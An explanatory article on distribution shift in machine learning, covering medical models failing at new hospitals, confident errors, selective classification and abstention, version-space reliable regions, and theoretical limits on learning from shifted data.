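# Using knowledge of where a model is reliable to act cautiously and collect data under distribution shift

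## When a model meets data unlike its training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. In the simplest kind of machine learning, the training data is a large set of examples, each pairing an input, such as an image of a tissue slide, with a label that gives the right answer, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. The trained model gives an answer for any input in the right format, even one that looks nothing like the examples. Deployment begins when people use the model on inputs that nobody has labelled.

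A distribution describes how often each kind of input and label occurs in a setting. The training distribution describes the examples a model learns from, and the deployment distribution (often called the test distribution) describes the data it receives after training. Developers usually measure accuracy by keeping some examples out of training and counting how many the trained model gets right. The result is a fair estimate of accuracy on more data from the same source, but on data from another source it is a guess whose reliability depends on how similar the two sources are.

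### A diagnostic model at a new hospital

Many of the best-documented cases come from medicine, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and practices. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The patches came from five hospitals, and the hospital used for testing contributed no training data. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the test hospital. Half the patches contained tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may come from harder slides at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues point out that a clean measurement would keep the test data fixed and vary only the training data, but the two figures for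 this dataset come from different test data.

Newer models have the same problem. Pathologists now often start from foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides and then adapted to particular tasks. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026), Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues tested two of them. One told two kidney cancers apart with 93.2% accuracy when the training and test patches came from the same hospital, and with 86.0% accuracy when they came from different hospitals. The other's accuracy at telling two lung cancers apart fell from 82.7% to 78.8%. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a review of 20 such models found none that was fully robust to a change of medical centre.

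A hospital that adopts one of these models has plenty of slides but few labels for them, since each label takes a pathologist's time. The unlabelled slides can still help adapt the model. Vardi and colleagues took labelled patches from one hospital and unlabelled patches from another, and adjusted the model so that its internal representations of the two sets matched. The kidney figure rose from 86.0% to 96.9%. The gain shrank from about 11 points to 6 when one cancer made up 70% of the new hospital's patches but the training patches were evenly split. Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed, but on their own they do not show which predictions are wrong.

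Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it as the classical setting. Formally, $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the label, $p_0$ is the training distribution and $p^*$ is the deployment distribution. A different tissue stain is a plausible example, since it changes the colours of a slide but not the tumour. Other shifts break this condition. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from several hospital systems. They labelled an X-ray from Mount Sinai in New York as positive even if the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, while the labels from the other sources were stricter. The same image could therefore have different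 labels depending on where it came from. Unlabelled data cannot establish whether covariate shift holds, so anyone who relies on it has to assume that it does.

### Errors made with confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and users treat it as the model's confidence. A clinic might accept high-confidence answers and send the rest to a specialist. It would then accept any high-confidence errors without review.

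In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three kinds of network to outline liver tumours on the CT scans of 103 patients, then ran them unchanged on 118 scans from other institutions. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The best network averaged 0.685 on patients from the original collection and 0.366 on the new scans.

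Tumour size explained most of the failures. Cases with less than 5 millilitres of tumour made up 1.9% of the training patients and 31.4% of the new ones, and each network failed completely on well over half of these cases. The three networks failed in different ways. In scans where a network missed the tumour entirely, the highest tumour probability it gave anywhere averaged between 0.41 and 0.46 for two of the networks. The average was about 0.98 for the third, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), because it had marked the wrong tissue as tumour.

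That difference determines whether a human check can work. When Kutlu and colleagues set aside the 30% of scans on which the best network was least confident, the rate of complete failures fell from 28.8% across all scans to 7.2% among the rest. The transformer reached an overlap of only 0.392 even after they set aside half the scans. However, the transformer may have had too little training, and much of the benefit for the best network came from 22 scans on which it marked no tumour. Every scan in the test contained a tumour, so a blank output was always an error. In a clinic that also scans healthy livers, a blank output would be a much weaker sign of error.

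Average accuracy on data like the training data gives little warning of these failures. If 1.9% of patients have small tumours, failing on every one of them lowers a model's average accuracy by only about two percentage points, which is easy to miss. A model can also get the old data right by relying on patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues used, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. A network could tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

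Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of this shortcut by drawing samples of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different balance between the two hospital systems. When the two systems had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those systems and 0.732 on patients from a third, in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the familiar systems and 0.641 in Indiana. A developer would normally test on the familiar systems and would see a better score, even though the model got worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, so its figures are rough, but the direction of the change is clear enough.

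Products in wide use have shown similar gaps. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its vendor reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports 0.63 from an outside evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Faster but Not Truer* also describes a study of four deployed clinical systems in which calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, worsened before the ability to rank patients by risk did, so a hospital that monitors only the ranking would detect the problem late.

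### The problem as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, includes distributional change among five practical problems related to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Some of its authors had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. The team worried more about systems that act. A cleaning robot that has never met a pet might try to wash one with soap. A program in charge of a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that a region is short of electricity, and overload the grid. Safety checks that depend on a trained model could also fail, without any warning.

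Amodei and colleagues assume a large amount of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. They want a model that often performs well on $p^*$, and they want to ensure that "it knows when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act conservatively or ask people for input. Here "knows" need only mean that the system computes a usable warning. A method can meet the second requirement even when the data are too strange for accurate prediction, by reporting a large expected error. An ordinary model is not guaranteed to meet either requirement, because its implicit contract, as the paper describes it, covers only the case where training and test distributions are identical, a condition "difficult to check and rare in practice".

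The paper also discusses what a system should do once it has detected a shift. The natural choice is to ask a person, but it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complicated, such as a full transcript, and there may be no time in an emergency. The system could instead switch to a conservative policy, a way of acting chosen for its safety. Control theory and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) already offered methods for finding such policies, but the authors knew of no work that had combined these methods with a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

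Agents that can act have further options. In a noisy room, a robot could move closer to the speaker. An agent could also test a doubtful chemical reaction in a controlled, low-stakes experiment, or practise on accented speech before it has to rely on understanding it. People do such things routinely. Reinforcement learning systems of the time did little of this, perhaps because their usual training environments were too simple to require it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called the problem of responding properly to unfamiliar data "mostly unexplored".

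### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

Abstention means declining to predict or act on an input. Systems usually use a threshold to decide when to abstain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a function that gives each input a confidence score. The system outputs the classifier's answer if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the fraction of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

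Suppose a model at a new hospital has judged ten tissue patches, and a pathologist has afterwards checked them all.

| Patch | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prediction | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

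With no threshold, the model answers all ten patches and gets four wrong, so coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. A threshold of 0.80 leaves patches A to F, of which only C is wrong. Coverage drops to 60% and selective risk to one in six, about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 increases selective risk to 25%, because C is still included but the system now answers only four patches. Excluding C requires a threshold above 0.95, which leaves only A and B, both correct, at 20% coverage. Avoiding this one confident error therefore means rejecting the four correct answers that scored below it. A score that ranked the answers perfectly would place all six correct ones above the four wrong ones, allowing 60% coverage with no errors. Rabanser and Papernot measure real classifiers against this ideal. In their experiments, which included lymph-node patches from an unseen hospital, distribution shift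 pushed classifiers further from it and left them "over-confidently wrong".

Both quantities belong to a particular distribution as well as to a model. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on decision systems built from language models, makes this explicit by writing the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ into the definition. In terms of a confidence score $g(x)$, a threshold $\tau$ and a predicted label $\hat{y}(x)$, selective risk is

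$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau) = \Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{y}(x) \neq y \mid g(x) \geq \tau\right].$$

A threshold that gives acceptable coverage and risk on one distribution may give neither on another. Kutlu and colleagues chose a threshold at which their transformer would answer 70% of the scans in one of two outside collections. At the same threshold, it answered 40.7% of the scans in the other.

### Three uses of a reliable region

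Distribution shift rarely makes all of a model's predictions unreliable. In the liver study, the networks that failed on most small tumours failed completely on only 2% to 7% of cases with more than 50 millilitres of tumour. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) therefore measures a clinical model's performance separately on new patients who resemble those in the development data and on those who do not. A model's reliable region is the set of inputs on which people can trust its predictions. The exact definition depends on what one assumes about the new data.

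A system that knows where its model is reliable can decline to answer, act cautiously or collect data when an input falls outside that region. These options match the responses that Amodei and colleagues listed. To decline well, the system needs to know how likely its answer is to be wrong on that particular input. To act cautiously, it also needs to know how much harm each possible mistake would do and which fallback is safe, since an unlikely error can be ruinous and even stopping can do harm. To collect data well, it needs to know which labels would improve later predictions. A few labelled examples of a tumour type missing from the training set could correct the model on many patients, but a badly blurred slide may stay unreadable however many labels a pathologist supplies.

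## What it means for a model to be reliable at a given input

A model is reliable at an input if the correctness of its prediction there follows from the training data and stated assumptions. A tumour detector can be reliable on one slide but not on another. Learning theory has a strict version of this definition, under which a reliable prediction is certain to be correct. This version is too strict for most large models, but it shows which assumptions the certainty depends on.

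### Agreement among the rules that fit

A rule assigns an output to every possible input. A learner chooses its rule from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a set of candidates such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. The candidates that label every training example correctly form the version space $V$. Ordinary training picks one member of $V$ to use on every input, although the data alone give no reason to prefer it to the others.

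The reliable region is the set of inputs on which all members of $V$ give the same output:

$$R = \{x : h(x) = h'(x) \text{ for all } h, h' \in V\}.$$

Suppose the hypothesis class is well-specified, meaning it contains the true rule $h^*$, and the training labels are correct. Then a learner that answers only on $R$ never makes an error. The true rule fits the training data, so it belongs to $V$. All members of $V$ give the same output at each $x$ in $R$, so that output is $h^*(x)$.

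The argument does not mention how often any input occurs, so it holds under any covariate shift, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

A learner that always abstains also makes no errors, so the aim is to answer as often as possible without error. No error-free method can answer outside $R$, because at any input outside $R$, two rules in $V$ disagree. Both fit everything the learner has seen, so either could be the true one, and any answer is wrong under at least one of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove this formally in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* and call the task perfect selective classification.

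### The same data under three hypothesis classes

Suppose each input is a single number and each label is positive or negative. Training inputs from 0 to 0.40 are labeled negative, those from 0.55 to 1 are labeled positive, and there are none in between. Deployment inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 2, so half of them are larger than any training input.

| Hypothesis class | Rules that fit the data | Ambiguous inputs | Share of deployment inputs |
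|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds: positive from $t$ upwards | $t$ between 0.40 and 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.15 / 2 = 7.5% |
| Intervals: positive from $a$ to $b$ | $a$ between 0.40 and 0.55, $b$ at least 1.0 | 0.40 to 0.55, and 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.15 / 2 = 57.5% |
| Any labelling at all | every rule that matches the training labels | every unseen input | 100% |

The reliable region therefore depends on the class as well as the data. A larger class leaves more rules in the version space, and these can disagree on more inputs. Labels for inputs between 0.40 and 0.55 would narrow that gap, but if the positive interval ends above 1, no number of examples from the training range can show where. Under the interval class, the ambiguous share cannot fall below 50% without labels from the new range.

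A learner that assumes too large a class may abstain unnecessarily, but one that assumes too small a class may give wrong answers. If the true rule is a threshold and the learner allows for intervals, it abstains on the upper half of the inputs but makes no errors. If the true rule is instead the interval from 0.5 to 1.2 and the learner assumes a threshold, it answers 92.5% of the inputs and labels everything above 1.2 positive, which makes 43% of its answers wrong. The learner cannot detect the problem from the training data, because a threshold fits them perfectly.

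### A parser that can answer "don't know"

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies this idea to semantic parsing, the translation of a question into a formal query that a database can run. The paper treats a question as a collection of words and a query as a collection of symbols. A rule, called a mapping, assigns zero or more symbols to each word, and the query combines the symbols assigned to the question's words. The training examples pair whole questions with whole queries, so the learner never sees which word produced which symbol.

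Their running example has three training pairs:

- "area of Iowa" gives {area, IA}
- "cities in Ohio" gives {city, OH}
- "cities in Iowa" gives {city, IA}

Exactly four mappings fit, and Khani and colleagues list them on a poster for the paper. All four map "Iowa" to IA and "Ohio" to OH. They differ in whether the symbol "city" comes from "cities" or "in", and whether the symbol "area" comes from "area" or "of". For the new question "area of Ohio", all four give {area, OH}, so the system answers. For "Ohio area", two give {area, OH} and the other two give only {OH}, so the system returns "don't know". The paper's "safe set" is the set of inputs on which every fitting mapping agrees, which is the same as the reliable region.

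Listing the mappings is impossible for a realistic vocabulary, so Khani and colleagues turned the problem into linear algebra. Let each row of a matrix $S$ count the words in one training question, let the matching row of $T$ count the symbols in its query, and let $M$ hold the number of times each word produces each symbol. A mapping fits the data when $SM = T$. If the entries of $M$ may be any real numbers, a question is safe exactly when adding and subtracting multiples of the training rows can produce its row of word counts. For example,

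$$\text{area of Ohio} = \text{cities in Ohio} - \text{cities in Iowa} + \text{area of Iowa}.$$

The words "cities", "in" and "Iowa" cancel. Applying the same sum to the queries gives {city, OH} − {city, IA} + {area, IA} = {area, OH}. In general, if a question's row is $x = \alpha^\top S$ for some list of multipliers $\alpha$, then every mapping $M$ that fits the training data gives $xM = \alpha^\top SM = \alpha^\top T$, which does not depend on $M$. No such sum produces "Ohio area", because "area" and "of" always occur together in the training questions.

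True mappings use only non-negative integers. Allowing other numbers simplifies the problem and adds mappings to the version space, which can shrink the safe set but cannot introduce an error.

The test is quick in a version that keeps the entries non-negative but drops the whole-number condition. The mappings that fit the training data then form a convex shape with flat faces in a high-dimensional space. During training, the program solves one linear optimisation problem to find a mapping $M_1$ inside this shape, then draws $M_2$ at random from a small ball around it. For each new question, it computes both mappings' outputs, answers if they match and abstains if they differ. Two mappings are enough because, if the fitting mappings disagree about a question, those that share $M_1$'s output form a slice with no thickness through the shape, and a random draw lands on that slice with probability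 zero.

The guarantee also holds when a limited number of labels are wrong. If an adversary has added or deleted at most $k$ symbols in the training queries, the learner keeps every mapping whose total discrepancy with the data is at most $k$. The true mapping is still among them, so the answers remain correct, but the safe set shrinks as $k$ grows. This works only with whole numbers. With real numbers, a mapping whose discrepancy is below $k$ can change slightly and still fit, so the mappings never agree exactly. The paper's alternative is to clean the data first, keeping a training example only if the other examples determine its output.

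They tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Precision, the fraction of answers given that are right, was 100% for every size of training set they tried. Recall, the fraction of all test questions answered correctly, was 70% for the symbols when they used all the training data. To produce a full query, the program must also put the symbols in order, and it answered only if exactly one arrangement was compatible with the training data. It could do this for 84% of the questions whose symbols it had predicted, so recall on full logical forms was 59%. The best parser of the time reached 91.1% on both measures but could not guarantee any individual answer.

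Khani and colleagues acknowledge that real questions break the method's assumptions, so the theorem does not explain the perfect precision on GeoQuery. At 59% recall, the method produced about 165 full queries without an error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. The training and test questions also came from the same collection, so the experiment provides little evidence about distribution shift. Khani and colleagues had also fitted the hypothesis class to the data. They used pairs of adjacent words because "largest" means different things in "largest river" and "largest city", and they merged two symbols. They also found that negative entries in $M$ helped, since one symbol appears in every query except those for questions with a proper noun. Someone who applied the method to a new domain would have to make such choices again, with no proof that the resulting class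 contained the true hypothesis.

### How much of the input space is left

A guarantee is of little use if it covers almost nothing. For a finite class, and for new inputs from the training distribution, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples,

$$\text{coverage} \geq 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|\mathcal{H}|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

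With 100 candidate rules, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, coverage is at least 92.8%. For a learner that answers every input, the standard bound replaces $|\mathcal{H}|\ln 2$ with $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$, which gives an error rate below 0.8% in the same setting. Eliminating those remaining errors may therefore require abstaining on as much as 7% of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no coverage bound that holds for all finite classes can improve on theirs by more than constant factors.

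Coverage can be much lower for infinite classes. Linear separators, for example, divide a plane by a straight line. Suppose the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each label. Between neighbouring training points, each arc curves towards the other class, so for any new point there, some line fits all the training data but puts that point on the wrong side. Every unseen input is therefore ambiguous, and coverage is zero however much data the learner has.

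This example is contrived, and the result is much better for inputs from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The abstention rate then falls roughly as $(\log m)^{d^2}/m$, where $d$ is the number of input features. Because of the exponent $d^2$, the bound is weak for inputs with many features unless the training set is enormous.

For linear separators, the method is also practical. The program adds the new input to the training set with a positive label and checks whether a line can still separate the two classes, then repeats the check with a negative label. If both checks succeed, either label is possible and the program abstains.

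These coverage results all assume that the new inputs come from the training distribution. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, asked how large the region stays when they do not. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one. Take the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs from $P$, and find the region where any two of these rules disagree. The share of $Q$ that falls in this region, divided by $r$, measures how much small uncertainties on the old data grow on the new data. The largest value of this ratio over all $r > \varepsilon$ is the disagreement coefficient from $P$ to $Q$, written $\Theta_{P \to Q}(\varepsilon)$. Given on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ training examples, the expected coverage on $Q$ is at least

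$$1 - \Theta_{P \to Q}(\varepsilon)\cdot\varepsilon - \delta.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. For linear separators, $d$ is about the number of input features.

In the one-number example, whether more data can shrink the bound on abstention towards zero depends on the class of rules. For thresholds, with a true threshold of 0.5, $\Theta$ is 2, so the bound shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. For intervals that end somewhere above 1, rules that agree on all of the training range disagree on half of the deployment inputs. The ratio is then at least $0.5/r$ for every $r$, so $\Theta\cdot\varepsilon$ never drops below one half, and more data from the training distribution cannot bring the bound below 50%.

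For linear separators, Balcan and colleagues proved that $\Theta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d}\,\log(d/\varepsilon)$ when both distributions are log-concave and isotropic. Log-concave distributions have a single peak and thin tails, like a Gaussian, and isotropic ones are centred at zero with the same spread in every direction. The guarantee loses little under such a shift, but the shift is mild because the distribution may change its shape but not its centre or spread. Data from a new hospital is unlikely to stay within that limit. The guarantee of correctness holds without it, even if the old and new inputs do not overlap at all, a case in which many earlier bounds on average error become vacuous.

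If no rule in the class is perfect, a learner can't be certain that its answers are correct, but weaker guarantees are possible. Balcan and colleagues replace the version space with the set of all rules whose training error is at most $\nu$, and answer only where these rules agree. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, showed that a learner can match the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers, and that under certain conditions it abstains less often as it gets more data. Their method must find the rule with the fewest training errors, which can take an impractical amount of computation, so they used an approximation.

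Balcan and colleagues leave open how to compute agreement efficiently for neural networks. Efficient computation would not be enough, because a large network can fit almost any labelling of its training data. The class of all functions it can represent is therefore close to the case in the last row of the table above, where the reliable region is empty. Practical methods narrow the class or aim for few errors instead of none. The Rejectron algorithm takes the second approach, using unlabelled deployment inputs to decide where to abstain.

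### Confidence, resemblance and average accuracy

Nobody can compute the exact region for a large model, so people use substitutes, each of which can be wrong. The most common is the model's confidence in its prediction. In the one-number example, logistic regression, a standard method that converts distance from the boundary into a probability, would assign a probability close to 1 that an input at 1.9 is positive, and its confidence at 0.56 would be much lower. If the true rule is an interval, the prediction at 0.56 is guaranteed and the one at 1.9 is a guess. The confidence scores rank the two inputs in the wrong order because they are based on one fitted rule and don't account for the other rules that fit equally well.

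El-Yaniv and Wiener likewise point out that thresholding confidence is not the best way to choose which inputs to answer when no errors are allowed. They improved a common method for linear classifiers, which rejects inputs near the decision boundary, by allowing it to reject an input only when classifiers in the version space disagree on it.

Resemblance to the training data isn't a safe guide to reliability either. An input at 0.50 has training examples on both sides but is ambiguous under all three classes. An input at 1.9 resembles nothing in the training set, but its label is certain under the threshold class. "Ohio area" is unsafe even though it contains only words from the training questions. Adding another word from those questions and changing the order makes it safe.

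Average accuracy does not show where a model's errors are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it can hide in current language models, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The paper uses these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all sixteen tries if it answered each question in a family four times.

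| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires all sixteen tries to be right. Some of that drop is expected because sixteen tries give sixteen chances to fail. If Gemini 4 Neon's errors were spread randomly across questions, it would get all sixteen right only 59% of the time. It did much better, so its errors must be concentrated on particular questions, and it is very dependable on most of the others. In that sense, these models have something like a reliable region.

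It is hard to tell where the region in which a model is reliable ends. The questions came in families of four, an original and three near-copies. For each of the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one question, and the model got the other three right on every try. Failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its near-copies. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions together had 11 failures. How hard humans found a question did not help either, since the models did no better on a family's original question when all four human testers had solved it than when one had missed it.

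Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so failures are probably rarer in everyday use. But this selection does not explain why three near-copies are easy and the fourth is hard.

Asking the model again only partly helps. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. Repeated runs compare one trained model's answers with each other, whereas version-space agreement compares different rules that fit the same data. The wording of the failed answers also gave little warning. An AI judge found some expression of doubt in 39% of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody counted how often correct answers expressed doubt, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful signal.

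### When the data fit more than one concept

About 8% of the wrong answers in that benchmark came from models that answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though someone had changed its key condition. Recalling the answer and reasoning from the text give the same result on the original riddle, so examples of the original cannot distinguish between the two.

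Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this problem with an old machine learning story. Developers train a neural network to detect tanks hidden in a forest, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days. The network learns to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The story may never have happened, but the pneumonia models made much the same mistake when they relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. A person looking at the photographs might notice that the labels could mean tanks, sunshine or brightness, and ask which the developers meant.

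Version-space agreement handles the fable correctly if the hypothesis class contains both the tank rule and the brightness rule. Both fit the training photographs but disagree about a tank under cloud, so the system abstains there. If the class contains brightness rules but no rule that recognises tanks, the rules all agree and the system gives a wrong answer. A class that is certain to contain the tank rule must be very rich, so it will also contain countless rules that no person would consider, such as one that depends on a few particular pixels. Many of these also fit the photographs, and they disagree almost everywhere, so the system would abstain on almost every new input. The system needs a class that includes every plausible concept and excludes the implausible ones, but the photographs do not determine which concepts are plausible.

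Asking people for more labels helps only if the questions distinguish between the possible concepts. Brightness is simple, so the network would probably learn it early. Arbital describes a system that then tries to refine its boundary by showing the user random pixels of medium brightness. The user answers "not tanks" each time, and the system concludes that tanks require very bright pictures. A photograph of a tank on a cloudy day would distinguish tanks from brightness, but the system must already have the concept of a tank to choose that photograph. Similarly, a learner that assumed a threshold could make all its queries between 0.40 and 0.55 and never check whether the positive labels stop somewhere above 1.

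Arbital suggests several ways to find that concept but tests none of them. A system could draw a narrower boundary around the positive examples, or look for features they share that the learned rule does not use. It could also suppress the concept it has learned and train again, to see whether a substantially different one fits the same data.

A commenter on the page doubts that the difficulty lies in learning. The commenter argues that a moderately sophisticated system could predict how a person would respond to each of the two possible classifications of an unusual picture, so the remaining task would be to make it act on that prediction. The reply is that designers can't assume this ability while the system is still using induction to learn what a "user" is or what a user wants. Easier inferences can guide harder ones, but the designers then have to establish how far they can trust the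 earliest inferences.

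## What has to be assumed about the new data

In the one-number example, the reliable region depended on the hypothesis class the learner assumed. A learner needs some assumption of this kind whenever it encounters inputs in deployment that the training data do not cover.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose again that the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The learner also has as many unlabelled deployment inputs as it wants. In world A, every input from 0.5 upwards is positive. In world B, inputs from 0.5 to 1 are positive and everything above 1 is negative. No method can tell which world it is in, for these reasons:

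1. The labelled training data look the same in both worlds, because the two rules agree on every input up to 1.
2. The unlabelled deployment inputs look the same too, because the worlds differ only in their labels.
3. A learning method turns data, and perhaps some random numbers, into answers. Given the same data, it gives the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds.
4. Above 1, every answer is right in one world and wrong in the other.

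Half the deployment inputs are above 1. A method that calls them all positive makes no errors on them in world A, but its overall error rate in world B is 50%. Tossing a coin for each one gives 25% in both worlds, and no method that answers every input can do better than 25% in its worse world. Abstaining above 1 avoids these errors but halves the coverage. Accuracy estimates have the same problem. The rule "positive from 0.5 upwards" is 100% accurate in world A and 50% accurate in world B, so any estimate of its accuracy computed from these data is at least 25 points off in one of them.

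Covariate shift holds in both worlds, since each has a single labelling rule for old and new inputs. Assuming it therefore rules out neither.

The argument also works when old and new inputs overlap a little. If a kind of input makes up one in 10,000 of the training distribution, a sample of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing none of it. In that case, the sample gives the learner no more information about those inputs than if the training distribution excluded them.

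The most disputable premise is that both worlds are possible. Ruling out world B, even if it seems far-fetched, requires an assumption about the labels above 1.

### Smoothness, pretraining and new labels

Similar inputs usually have similar labels, which is one reason to dismiss world B, but this only settles the labels near the training data. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ is positive, and suppose $\eta$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\eta$ is 1 at the last training input, $x = 1$, it stays above one half for a distance of $1/(2L)$ beyond it, so "positive" remains the better guess there. But if $\eta$ rises from 0 at 0.40 to 1 at 0.55, then $L$ is at least $1/0.15$, or about 6.7, and the guarantee extends at most 0.075 beyond 1. It doesn't determine the labels between 1.075 and 2. One could assume that $\eta$ changes more slowly above 1 than around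 0.5, but the training data contain no evidence for or against that.

Smoothness also requires a measure of distance. A photograph of a tank under cloud is close in brightness to one of an empty forest under cloud, and close in content to one of a tank in sunshine. The labels are smooth when distance is measured by content, but not when it is measured by brightness.

Pretraining on very large and varied data leaves fewer inputs that are new to a model, which reduces the number of inputs on which the two worlds can differ. However, most of that data has no labels for the task, and in the one-number example, unlabelled inputs between 1 and 2 did not help. Pretraining helps if it leads the model to represent inputs with the same label in similar ways, but we have to assume it has done so for the new data. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that if a learned representation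 is useful on some new distribution, there are infinitely many other distributions on which it does worse than ignoring the input. The proof relies on covariate shift placing no constraint on labels outside the original data.

Those bad distributions may be rare in practice, and pretraining can be good evidence that they are. That evidence can justify betting on world A, but it doesn't guarantee it. The two pathology foundation models described earlier still lost about 4 and 7 points of accuracy between hospitals.

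The argument does not apply to new labels, because they differ between the worlds. A single label at 1.5 is enough to tell A from B, but it does not rule out a third world in which the labels turn negative at 1.6. If a model is right on all 100 deployment inputs drawn at random, its error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, since a model with a 3% error rate would get all 100 right less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 labels. These error rates are averages over the distribution that supplied the labels, and guarantees for individual inputs face further limits.

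The learner can infer much more from labels if it also makes an assumption about the rule. If it knows that the true rule is an interval, a positive label at 1.5 determines the label of every input between 0.55 and 1.5.

### Impossibility theorems for adaptation and detection

In unsupervised domain adaptation, as *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) defines it, a learner has labelled examples from one distribution and only unlabelled inputs from another, and tries to do well on the second. In 2010 Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál studied two conditions that might make this possible under covariate shift. Let $P$ be the old distribution and $Q$ the new one. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any single rule in the class achieves on the two:

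$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{err}_Q(h)\right].$$

The divergence $D$ measures how different the two sets of inputs look to rules in the class. For any two rules, take the share of old inputs on which they disagree and the share of new inputs on which they disagree. $D$ is the largest gap between these shares over all pairs of rules. (The literature often uses twice this number.)

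*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a proof that covariate shift plus only one of a small $\lambda$ or a small $D$ is not enough to guarantee a low error. In either case, the learner's error can exceed one half with a probability above one half.

For example, suppose the class is all intervals and every deployment input lies between 1 and 2. The rule in each world is an interval, so $\lambda$ is zero in both, but any method that must answer has an error of at least 50% in one of them. $D$ is 1 here, its largest possible value, because two intervals can agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones.

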